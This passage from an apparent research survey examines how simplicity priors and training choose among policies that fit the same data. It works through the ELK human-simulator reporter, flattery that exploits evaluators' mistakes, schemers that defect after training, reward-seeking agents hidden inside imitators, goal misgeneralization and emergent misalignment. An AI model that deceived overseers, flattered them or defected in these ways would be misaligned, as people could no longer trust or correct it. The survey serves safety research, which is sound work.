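The last row compares the two policies of the running example. Suppose the long policy is the wanted one and its measured loss is 0.2 lower per decision. At the higher learning rate, its weight matches the short policy's after about 146,000 of the million decisions. Around that point, its share of their combined weight rises from 1 to 99 per cent within about 200 decisions. At the lower rate, matching the short policy's weight would take almost 1.5 million decisions, so the short policy has more weight throughout.

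If both policies have the same measured loss in every round, A stays at zero and the ratio never changes. If their lengths differ by 50 bits, the learner practically never follows the longer policy, however much data it sees. A length difference that hardly affects a regret bound can therefore determine which of two tied policies the learner follows.

A bad short policy on the list does no harm by itself. Each policy on the list gives a regret bound, which is an upper limit on the learner's loss, and all these limits apply at once. If the bad policy is 100 bits long and loses 0.5 per decision, while the wanted one is 10,000 bits long and loses 0.2, the wanted policy gives a far lower limit despite its length, and the other limit is irrelevant. The bad policy becomes a problem when its measured loss is as low as the wanted policy's, because a learner can then satisfy both bounds while doing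 exactly what the bad policy does.

### Saying what is true or what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) constructs a case in which two very different policies tie. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake picture of it. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

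Two kinds of reporter fit this training. The direct translator reads the diamond's location from the predictor's state and reports it. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. As long as people judge the training cases correctly, both give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ when a theft is too clever for people to notice, because the simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

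The translator may be longer than the simulator, even though it has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator has to include a whole model of how people reason. The simulator's length depends only on people, but the translator may have to grow as the predictor's way of describing the world becomes less like ours.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only cell counts and think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes 10,000 bits, people distinguish 20 kinds of object, and the patterns have no short description.

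| Size of each pattern | Translator, all 20 objects | Translator, one object | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 cells | 2,000 bits | 100 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 100 × 100 cells | 200,000 bits | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 1,000 × 1,000 cells | 20 million bits | 1 million bits | somewhat more |

Training a separate reporter for a single question helps the translator, as the third column shows, because the simulator needs its model of people even to answer one question. Large enough patterns cancel this advantage too. Christiano and colleagues admit that their examples are not very realistic. They look for any conceivable situation, however unlikely, in which a training strategy fails, so the counterexample refutes a general guarantee but is little evidence of how likely failure is in practice.

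A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already inferred, while the simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning from the video. The advantage disappears if imitating human reasoning about the training cases takes little computation and searching the predictor's state takes a lot. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly chosen set of hard questions would make the penalty work.

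In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the ELK report, offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. One proposal was to penalise any reporter that developers could easily turn into a predictor of human behaviour. The counterexample is a human simulator whose workings are scrambled so that it is hard to convert. If the plain simulator is much shorter and faster than the translator, the scrambled one is still shorter and faster, and it avoids the penalty. If a rival is d bits shorter than the wanted policy, the weight ratio still favours it as long as scrambling adds fewer than d bits. Another proposal was to require that the reporter's answers change only slightly when the predictor's state does. That fails if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, because inserting the word "not" barely changes the text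 but should reverse the answer.

A different answer is that the translator need not store the patterns at all. Carlsmith makes a related point in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. A capable model will have concepts such as honesty anyway, so only the extra bits needed to point to one count. If the model has 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, a pointer takes 50 bits on average under a reasonable code. Carlsmith expects the details to be tricky, but using pointers would shrink the gap between two reporters from many thousands of bits to a few dozen. This works only if the predictor already has a concept of where the diamond is. It would also shorten the simulator, since a predictor that models people well already has a concept of what they would say.

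### Evaluators' mistakes, with and without a pattern

The cases so far assume that the evaluators make no mistakes. Each mistake lowers the simulator's measured loss relative to the translator's, because the simulator copies it. If the translator is shorter, it stays ahead until the mistakes cancel its advantage in length. When that advantage is 8,000 bits, as in the first row of the last table, the simulator catches up after about 235,000 mistakes at the lower learning rate and 23,500 at the higher one. Christiano and colleagues call this a margin of error and suggest ways to keep the number of mistakes within it. For example, evaluators could penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, so that their doubtful judgements don't count.

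Compact policies have the greatest advantage when the evaluators' mistakes have no pattern. An honest rule treats all questions alike, while a policy that exploits the mistakes has to specify each one. Suppose there are 10,000 questions, each of which comes up 100 times in a million decisions, and the evaluators are wrong about 100 of them. Listing those 100 takes about 803 bits, or eight bits per mistake. Adding this list to the honest rule lowers its measured loss by 10,000 units over the million decisions. At the lower learning rate, the exploiting policy needs a reduction of 23,600 to catch up, so the honest rule stays ahead. At the higher learning rate it needs only 2,360, and it overtakes the honest rule after about a quarter of the run.

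Mistakes that follow a pattern take far fewer bits to exploit. If the evaluators' 100 mistakes are all cases where they prefer flattery, a rule for flattering them might take 50 bits. That rule would overtake the honest rule at either rate, and at the lower rate it would do so after about 147,000 decisions.

Even when mistakes are scattered, the prior protects only against policies that can't learn. A policy could follow the honest rule the first time it meets a question and afterwards give whichever answer scored best the time before. This might add 200 bits, and the policy needs no list of mistakes because the feedback reveals each one. If the questions repeat in a fixed order, it catches up with the honest policy after about 600,000 decisions at the lower rate and about 69,000 at the higher one. The prior therefore protects best against mistakes that are scattered and rarely recur.

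### Short rules with long tables

The same trick helps when the wanted policy is long only because it includes many facts. An assistant may need a simple rule plus thousands of facts about the person it works for. Suppose the rule takes 100 bits and the facts form a table of 9,900 yes-or-no entries, so the whole policy takes 10,000 bits.

The ideal regret bound against the policy with the right table is 58,900. But a policy that starts with an empty table, guesses each entry at random and corrects it from feedback might take only 300 bits to describe. The learner's regret against that policy is at most 10,200, and the policy makes about 4,950 wrong guesses. The learner's regret against the right table is therefore at most about 15,100, roughly a quarter of the direct bound. This works only if feedback eventually covers every entry. If an entry is never checked, all versions of it score the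 same, and nothing favors the right one.

Reinforcement learning with a simplicity prior over environments has a similar problem. If an agent has to match a rival that knows both the template and an n-bit string, it can take a very long time to catch up when n is large, because it has to learn the n bits. One proposed remedy changes the rival by using a notion called sophistication, which divides the shortest description of an object into a program and its input data, and takes the shortest program for which the two together are still about as short as possible. The remedy groups environments by this program. The rival then knows the template but has to learn the string, as the agent does, so the agent is no longer measured against knowledge that nobody could have had at the start. This gives an overseer a weaker guarantee, but a more realistic one when the string consists of facts that the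 system can learn while it works.

### Inferring what a person wants

An overseer might want a system to find out what someone wants and help them get it. The system observes only what the person does, and people make mistakes, so it has to separate their goals from their errors. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R scores each action in each situation, and the planner p, which contains all the person's skills and biases, turns a reward function into behaviour.

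In a well-known experiment, subjects paid more for a bottle of wine after writing down a high but irrelevant number. A reasonable explanation is that they like wine and are easily swayed. The following pairs explain the behaviour equally well.

| Planner | Reward function | What the person would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
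| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what happens and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | The same with a minus sign | Hates every action taken and always errs |
| The reasonable planner, reversed | The reasonable reward, reversed | Wants the opposite and fails at everything |

All these pairs predict the same behaviour, so we couldn't tell them apart even if we knew exactly what the person would do in every situation. A system that maximises the reversed reward would do the person as much harm as it could.

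Mindermann and Armstrong prove that a simplicity prior does not rule out the first three pairs. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits, including the shortest, yields the behaviour. A few more symbols then turn the behaviour into each of the first three pairs. Each is therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair that fits, provided that the language can express such conversions briefly. The length of the fourth pair is likewise within a constant of the length of the reasonable pair.

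The paper also conjectures that the reasonable pair is much longer than the shortest. Such a pair implies how badly the person errs in every situation, and judgements about this differ between cultures and even within one person. Despite centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple way to infer someone's goals from their behaviour.

This last part is open to a serious objection. The degenerate pairs all contain the person's behaviour, so they must include something that generates it. If the shortest generator is a mind with the reasonable goals and biases, then the degenerate pairs consist of that generator plus a few symbols, and the reasonable pair is the shortest. The complexity of human goals doesn't refute this objection, because human behaviour is complex too. An argument like the one for degenerate pairs would also count against physics, because one could replace the laws of nature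 with the single law that whatever happened had to happen.

Defenders of the conjecture answer that the reasonable pair determines both the behaviour and the errors, while a degenerate pair determines the behaviour and only trivial errors. The reasonable pair must therefore be longer, unless some short procedure derives the errors from the behaviour. The objection depends on such a procedure existing, and nobody has produced one. The shortest description of a brain might not divide into goals and planning.

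The theorem is compatible with very different weights for the reasonable pair. If that pair is the shortest and each conversion adds 20 bits, it has about a million times the weight of any one of the others. If it is 1,000 bits longer than the degenerate pairs, it has practically no weight.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a system needs some assumption about what counts as a reasonable goal, which it cannot get from observation. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* adds that the assumption can be far shorter than the goal it picks out. Suppose a program reads an agent's source code, looks for one component that turns histories into numbers and another that picks actions by consulting the first, and returns the first as the agent's reward function. The program may be short even if the reward function is enormous. It can't succeed on every possible agent, because no program can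 check such properties of all code, and it would find nothing in a human brain. A version for people would have to be longer, but not necessarily as long as a list of everything people value. The wanted policy could then be fairly short for a system that has access to the person.

### Short programs with aims of their own

A short policy may also contain a reasoner that behaves well only while this serves some other goal. Carlsmith examines an argument that simplicity favours such policies. According to the argument, almost any long-term goal gives a capable system a reason to score well in training, so that it can pursue the goal later. A search for simple policies could therefore select one with the simplest of these goals, while the wanted behaviour requires a particular goal that may be complicated.

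Carlsmith doubts that simplicity gives scheming much of an advantage. By the pointer argument, the wanted goal takes perhaps 50 more bits to specify than the simplest one. If each bit takes one parameter, that is one part in 20 billion of a model with a trillion parameters. A scheming system also has to work out when to behave and when to stop, which may need extra machinery. Carlsmith also doubts that training selects so strongly for simplicity, because it would then favour the simplest goal of all, such as making as much hydrogen as possible, even in a system trained to collect gold coins.

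The first of these points is about trained networks, where nobody knows how much one bit of length changes a policy's odds. Under a literal simplicity prior, a 50-bit difference favors the shorter policy by about 10^15 to 1, which decides between the two policies if they do equally well in training. The extra machinery then matters more, because the wanted policy wins only if that machinery adds more than 50 bits to the other policy.

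A stranger version involves no training. The list of all programs includes short ones that simulate a whole universe from simple laws. Intelligent beings might evolve in such a universe, realise that a learner somewhere uses their world's output as a policy, and supply good decisions until bad ones would serve them better. A prior that also penalises computing time would give this program very little weight, because simulating a universe to produce one decision is extremely slow.

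Regret bounds limit the damage such a policy can do, whatever its goals. Suppose it is 50 bits shorter than the wanted policy, matches its loss for years, and then starts making decisions with loss 1 where the wanted policy has loss 0. Each bad decision multiplies its weight relative to the wanted policy by exp(−η), so the learner makes about 1,470 bad decisions at the lower rate, or 147 at the higher one, before switching to the wanted policy. A thousand such policies could not do a thousand times the damage, because all policies share a total weight of at most one, and the bound against the wanted policy limits their combined damage.

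As before, the bound covers only measured loss and assumes a low-stakes setting, because a treacherous policy given the chance could do irreversible harm with a single decision. Where these conditions hold, the bound protects against schemers without anyone having to identify them first.

### Good behaviour until something new happens

A policy that behaves well until some event and then changes is usually longer than one that simply behaves well, because it has to specify the event and the new behaviour. If this takes 100 extra bits, a simplicity prior gives the policy about 10^-30 times the good policy's weight. A learner that averages over policies would almost never act on it. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this tiny weight can still be dangerous if a second system searches for ways to use it.

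In one constructed case, an agent maximises reward but must stay close, in KL divergence, to a model that imitates trusted people. This model is an ideal Bayesian imitator with a simplicity prior over all programs.

1. Take any program that fits the trusted people's behaviour so far. Change it so that after some event E, which has never happened, it does whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward.
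2. The change adds a fixed number of bits, Δ. They cover a description of E, of the reward and of a search for good plans. "Maximise reward" is a short instruction even when the resulting plans are intricate.
3. Until E happens, the changed program predicts exactly what the original does, so no amount of data lowers its relative weight.
4. When E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's weight therefore expects reward-maximising behaviour from then on. An agent that behaves in this way has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, for the rest of its life.

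With Δ = 100, the total is 69 nats, or 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions. In the earlier comparison of priors and reference models, an unlikely response added a lot to the total at every prompt. The result is different here because this imitator conditions on earlier actions. After a few strange actions it assigns them higher probability, so each further one adds almost nothing.

More training data barely helps. It can only rule out events that have already happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They suggest that self-driving cars face this problem in practice, since new road conditions keep turning up even after a huge amount of driving.

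Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher in a chat of 256 tokens and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The unmodified model played the student and also served as the imitator. With a total KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and after a few silent turns the imitator predicted more silence. A judge model preferred the unmodified teacher in 89 per cent of comparisons. Even agents with a budget of 10 nats shifted somewhat towards silence. Ten nats correspond to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that as many as 1 in 22,000 real conversations have a teacher who keeps ignoring the student.

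The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can, for a small penalty, push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would not follow. It doesn't test whether the best plans for earning reward are simple to describe, because silence is simple for other reasons. The theorem's imitator also cannot be computed.

Online learning can make the same switch without a separate optimiser. If seizing control of the reward signal lowers the measured loss, the changed policy gains weight relative to the good one after E. At the lower learning rate, a lead of only 2,940 units of loss is enough to offset 100 extra bits. A simplicity prior therefore protects less well against a hidden change of behaviour when the change lowers the measured loss.

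To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the cautious one from 2021, which asks for help when plausible candidates disagree. As long as the true demonstrator is among the candidates, an agent within a given KL budget of this imitator is within the same budget of the demonstrator, so it will never do something the demonstrator would never do. However, the agent may often have to ask before acting, and nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

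### Does Occam's razor apply to policies?

None of these cases explains why anyone should want a policy to be simple. For predictions, the familiar reason is that probabilities must sum to one, so a forecaster can't give every hypothesis a high probability. Even this is disputed. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argues that learning theory would equally support algorithms that favour the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that he leaves out key elements of the theory, which exclude such algorithms.

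There doesn't seem to be a fixed total of value to divide among policies, so learning that one is better than expected doesn't make any other worse. A huge table of situations and actions does as well as a simple rule that picks the same actions. Common reinforcement learning methods fit this view, since they often add a bonus for varied actions, which doesn't make a policy internally simpler. Penalties on large weights are more common in the parts of a system that predict something, such as future reward.

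One defence of favouring simple policies is that they follow from simple beliefs. If an agent believes a simple theory of its environment, then "do what is best according to this theory" describes its policy and is only slightly longer than the theory. Good policies therefore have short descriptions without any separate preference for them. When finding the best action is too hard, the agent uses a shortcut, which the description must also include. Some researchers also treat the agent's own actions as one more thing to predict, on the assumption that all will go well, which makes Occam's razor for policies a special case of Occam's razor for predictions. Critics reply that the preference for simple actions in this scheme is an assumption with no evident purpose.

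Noise is a firmer reason to favour short policies. A developer who can't calculate how good a policy is has to estimate it from trials, and when many policies are compared, the one with the highest estimate has usually been lucky. With a million trials and scores between 0 and 1, luck can inflate the highest average by roughly 0.006 among all 100-bit policies and 0.06 among all 10,000-bit ones. This is the usual argument for simple hypotheses, applied to estimates of value. The regret bounds involve a similar tradeoff, because total prior weight is limited even though utility may not be, so a better guarantee for some policies means a worse one for others. However, as with Shalizi's random programs, this is a reason to favour a small set of policies chosen in advance, and those policies could be long.

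Other arguments are more practical. A search may only find simple solutions, so we lose nothing by assuming that one exists, even if the assumption is false. Simple rules also make an agent easier for others to predict and leave fewer borderline cases for someone to exploit. This last argument matters most to an overseer, who could read a short policy before approving it, but only if it is written in a code that people can read. The 26-byte update that improved a language model's mathematics consists of coefficients of random matrices, and a reader can't tell from them what the model will do.

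## Experiments on which of several fitting policies networks learn

The constructed cases assume a learner that follows its prior exactly. Gradient descent has no explicit prior, but when several policies fit the training data, the network still learns one of them. Experimenters can study which one it learns by training a network on data that two or more policies fit, then testing it on inputs where those policies differ.

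### Random networks and simple functions

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 zeros and ones describes a function completely, and there are 2^128 functions. The complexity K of a function was roughly the length of its string after compression with a Lempel–Ziv compressor, which looks for repeated stretches.

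In the first experiment, Mingard and colleagues set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times, without training it, and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function with complexity K fell roughly as 2^(−K), much as under a simplicity prior, although nobody had built one into the network. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, which cancels this fall, so the random network was about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity.

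A slightly weaker bias would not be enough. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.8K), functions with K = 120 would together be about a million times as likely as functions with K = 20. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the weights from a distribution with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network nearly always produced a complex one.

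They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs until every training answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. About 10^19 functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The network with the stronger bias toward simplicity did much better when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. The strongly biased network most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the other typically learned a more complex one.

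Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the learned functions. They multiplied the probability of each complexity in random networks by the chance that the best functions of that complexity fit the data. The result was close to what gradient descent produced. On the image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10, more widely spread initial weights again led to more errors, but the networks were too large for the full calculation. The work explains why large networks generalise at all, but leaves open what the optimiser adds, which may matter a good deal in large language models.

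### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. In *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) point out that training a model to predict each example from the earlier ones minimises the length of a prequential code, in which sender and receiver keep relearning from everything sent so far. A short code requires good predictions from few examples, and they argue that this favours simple rules.

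To test the argument, they trained two Transformers of the same design on many small problems. One was trained to predict new examples, and the other only to reproduce examples already in its prompt, with a bottleneck in the network to keep it from looking them up. Given 15 noisy points from a straight line or a cubic curve, the second model fitted polynomials of needlessly high order, while the model trained to predict stayed close to the true curve. That model also made better predictions on the other problems when there were few examples, but the difference disappeared when there were many.

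The simpler rule was the right one there because the true curves were simple. The results differed for the game Mastermind. The learner sees guesses at a secret code of eight digits, each from 1 to 6, and their scores, and must predict the score of a new guess. There are about 1.7 million codes, so someone who knows the rules can specify the right policy in 21 bits. The Transformer did better than a small network trained from scratch by gradient descent when there were few examples, but worse when there were many, because it underfitted. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that a single pass through a fixed number of layers allows too little computation, whereas gradient descent can continue for as long as needed.

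Given a description of the game and some examples, GPT-4 did worse than a baseline that ignored the guess and predicted each score in proportion to how often it had occurred so far. So a particular learner can fail to learn a policy that has a very short description, even if the learner was trained to minimize code length.

### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known case of a network learning the wrong policy when two fit the training data comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. During training the coin is always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward. When *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested agents on levels with the coin in a random place, they tended to miss it and run to the end.

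Counting coins understates the problem because an agent can pick one up in passing. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It ran straight past the coin instead of seeking it out.

Varying the coin's position during training fixes this. The original experiments found that the more often the coin was placed randomly, the less often agents ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. The 2023 work had some success with an agent that kept learning on the test levels without reward information and came to pursue the coin.

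The original paper's main suggested explanation was a bias towards simplicity. This is plausible, since running right doesn't require recognising a coin, but testing it requires measuring complexity. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) do this for a similar game in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. A mouse moves on an 11 by 11 grid and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is often in the top-left corner but can be anywhere. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is low if a large region of nearby weight settings performs almost as well as the current one.

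The mouse learned in stages. These are the averages over 25 training runs.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Heads for the cheese | 329 |

The intended policy was the most complex of the three, and the network learned it last. A developer who stopped training at the second stage would have a mouse that mostly goes to the corner.

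Elliott and colleagues also prove a formula for when an idealised Bayesian learner switches from a simple policy to a better but more complex one. The switch comes roughly when n/ln n, where n is the number of episodes, exceeds the difference in the policies' coefficients divided by the difference in their average reward. The coefficients of the last two stages differ by about 203. If heading for the cheese earns 0.01 more per episode than going to the corner, the learner switches after about 250,000 episodes, and if it earns 0.001 more, after about three million. If the cheese is always in the corner, the rewards are equal and the learner never switches. The same happened in real training in an earlier experiment, where the agent kept going to the corner after the cheese had moved. It is unknown how closely gradient descent follows the formula in general.

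### Narrow and general misalignment

Emergent misalignment provides the clearest comparison of two fitting policies in language models. A model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow field often gives harmful answers on other topics too. Experts had not expected this, according to a survey mentioned in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by Turner, Soligo and colleagues. The same group then investigated why it happens in a research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*.

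The training data were 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. One policy that fits them gives bad advice only on medical questions, and another gives bad advice on everything. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the broader policy. The model gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones.

The group first tried to get the narrow policy by mixing in good advice from other fields. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and with less than that it learned neither policy well. When about one example in twelve was bad, general misalignment fell to zero, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time. Adding a penalty to training worked better. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one in another field, such as finance, and training penalised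 KL divergence from the original model's predictions on these parallel examples. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The penalty had to be large, because a model trained with a smaller one looked narrow but became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes to its weights.

They made three such pairs of models. They made one by adding a single fixed vector to the model's internal activity and the other two with LoRA adapters of different sizes. They then compared the narrow and general versions in several ways.

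1. They rescaled each solution to a range of norms and measured its loss on the medical training data. The narrow solution usually needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and this loss was still higher than the general solution's.
2. They added random noise to each solution. The narrow one deteriorated faster.
3. They removed the penalty from the narrow model and kept training on the medical data. It became generally misaligned.

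A paper version followed in 2026. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarises the work's explanation in the same terms, saying that the general solution needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable.

The general policy had a lower loss than the narrow one even on the medical data, so gradient descent would tend to favour it even without a preference for simplicity. The result therefore does not show that the network chose the simpler of two equally good policies. One reader of the research update could see why being evil in general might be simpler, but not why it should be better at giving bad medical advice. The reply was that the narrow policy has to classify each question as medical or not, and logarithmic loss penalises rare mistakes severely. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer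 a probability of 0.9. The narrow model gives it 0.95 in 97 per cent of cases, but mistakes the other 3 per cent for non-medical questions and gives it 0.001. The narrow model gives the bad answer a higher probability on average, but its loss is 0.26 nats, compared with 0.11 for the general model.

The reader was not convinced, since a language model should be good at recognising medical questions and could lean towards "yes" when in doubt. The reply presented its argument as an intuition that had not yet been tested. If the argument is right, simplicity helps indirectly, because a simpler policy has fewer parts to get wrong.

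Another reader was not very surprised by the result, because GPT-4o wrote the harmful answers under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and a model can probably learn that instruction more easily than the same instruction with a condition attached. This fits the earlier argument about pointers, since the pretrained model may already have a concept of someone who gives harmful advice, and adding "only on medical questions" takes extra bits. Why language models have such a compact concept of misalignment is still an open question. There was also a dispute over whether the misalignment is broad, and Soligo answered that the group defines fields by subject, so a spread from medical to non-medical answers counts as broad.

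### How much evidence reverses the preference

Kaczér and colleagues looked for ways to let a model learn a narrow harmful task without becoming generally misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples and in some runs added 5 per cent ordinary, harmless conversations. The best version used conversations that misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does, and left out refusals. The results for medical advice follow.

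| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice only | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| With a KL penalty on the medical data | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| With 5% random conversations | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| With 5% selected conversations | 1.5% | 52.4% |

About 270 well-chosen examples were thus enough for the model to learn something close to the narrow policy. In terms of the earlier calculation, these examples give the narrow policy an advantage in measured loss that outweighs the other policy's head start. The KL penalty worked less well here than in the earlier experiments because it applied to the medical examples, where the model was supposed to change.

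These figures are hard to reconcile with the research update, in which mixed data failed. The two experiments used different models and different harmless data. One set of harmless data covered many kinds of conversation, and the other covered advice in a few other fields. The smaller model was also less misaligned to begin with. Kaczér and colleagues ran each condition in the table once, so small differences between rows mean little. But the drop from 20 per cent to under 5 is large, and it appeared on their other advice datasets too.

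### When good behaviour looks easier

A bias towards simple policies should sometimes favour the behaviour people want. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report early results that seemed to show this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment rose quickly in the first phase and collapsed after only 40 examples of safe advice. It did not return in the third phase, which made good behaviour look like the more stable solution.

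However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again, and the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared. They conclude that both misalignment and recovery depend heavily on superficial features of the data. They did not compare narrow with general solutions, so their finding doesn't contradict the research update, but the general solution's advantage might not hold under similar changes to the data.

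*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) provides better evidence. Krestnikov trained small Transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in another they all followed the same false rule. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in the data would give the correct solution half its probability.

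Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce, and the table gives the correct solution's share of the total. Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one could mislead. If an error can take ten forms, a model that reproduces frequencies might give 50 per cent to the correct solution and 5 per cent to each wrong one. The correct solution would then win every such comparison, even though the wrong ones together are just as probable.

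| Parameters | Random errors | Consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest model preferred correct solutions, and only when the errors were random. The small models' low figures are partly an artefact, because these models give some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in the data. The figures for the false rule are slightly below half mainly because its solutions were shorter. With the usual comparison against a single wrong solution, the largest model would have seemed to prefer the correct one 87 per cent of the time.

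This resembles the constructed case of evaluators' mistakes, where a simplicity prior protects against scattered mistakes but not against those with a pattern. Krestnikov tested this explanation directly, using false rules that needed a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, and the results contradicted it. If longer rules were harder to learn, the correct solution's share should have risen with the size of the table, but in the largest model it was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 per cent. The first figure is also puzzling, because a rule with one constant is perfectly consistent and the model still favoured the correct solution.

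A further experiment, with models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, changed only how the data's author chose the wrong solution to each problem. When the choice followed a pattern that the model could learn, the correct solution's share dropped from about 55% to 43%. Whether the model can predict the errors therefore seems to matter, even if the length of the rule behind them does not. The experiment concerned mathematical correctness and included no evaluator to please, so it does not show whether a truthful reporter is easier to learn than one that says what people would believe.

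### Four measures of simplicity

These experiments use different measures of simplicity, which can rank the same two policies differently. The generally misaligned model needed a smaller change to its weights than the narrow one, but its answers were about twice as far from the original model's by KL divergence, on both medical and general questions. A penalty on the size of the weight change therefore favours the general policy, while a penalty on KL divergence from the original model favours the narrow one.

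A norm also depends on which weights represent the policy. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten can change the norm without changing any output. The local learning coefficient has a similar problem, because it describes a particular setting of the weights, while a description length describes the policy. In the final stage of the mouse experiment, the coefficient gradually fell in every run while the policy hardly changed, because training kept moving to simpler representations of the same behaviour.

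The frequency of a function among random networks is a property of the function, but it is not a program length either. The relation that Mingard and colleagues rely on only sets an upper limit on frequency, so complex functions can't be common, but a simple one may still be rare. Their complexity measure is also only a stand-in for program length. A short program can print a million binary digits of pi, yet a Lempel–Ziv compressor can barely shorten them.

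Function frequencies come closest to a prior in the theorem's sense, because they are fixed before training and sum to one. Even the network with the weaker bias gave the simplest functions a probability of about 3 × 10^(−14), which corresponds to 45 bits instead of the 128 needed to list all the outputs. A learner that started from these frequencies and applied exponential weights exactly would have the corresponding regret bounds. A network trained by gradient descent only resembles such a learner, and the resemblance has been strongest in tests where the network ends up fitting all its training data. A regret bound, however, also has to cover cases where a policy that did well for a long time starts to do badly.

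Experiments on fine-tuned language models show which of two solutions training reached, but not how likely each was. To measure the general solution's initial advantage in bits, an experimenter would have to gradually add evidence for the narrow policy, find the point at which training switches to it, and check that the same number of bits predicts the switch for other datasets and learning rates. Kaczér and colleagues varied the share of harmless conversations between 1 and 50 per cent, but the effect of each conversation depended on how they had selected it, so a count of conversations does not give a number of bits.
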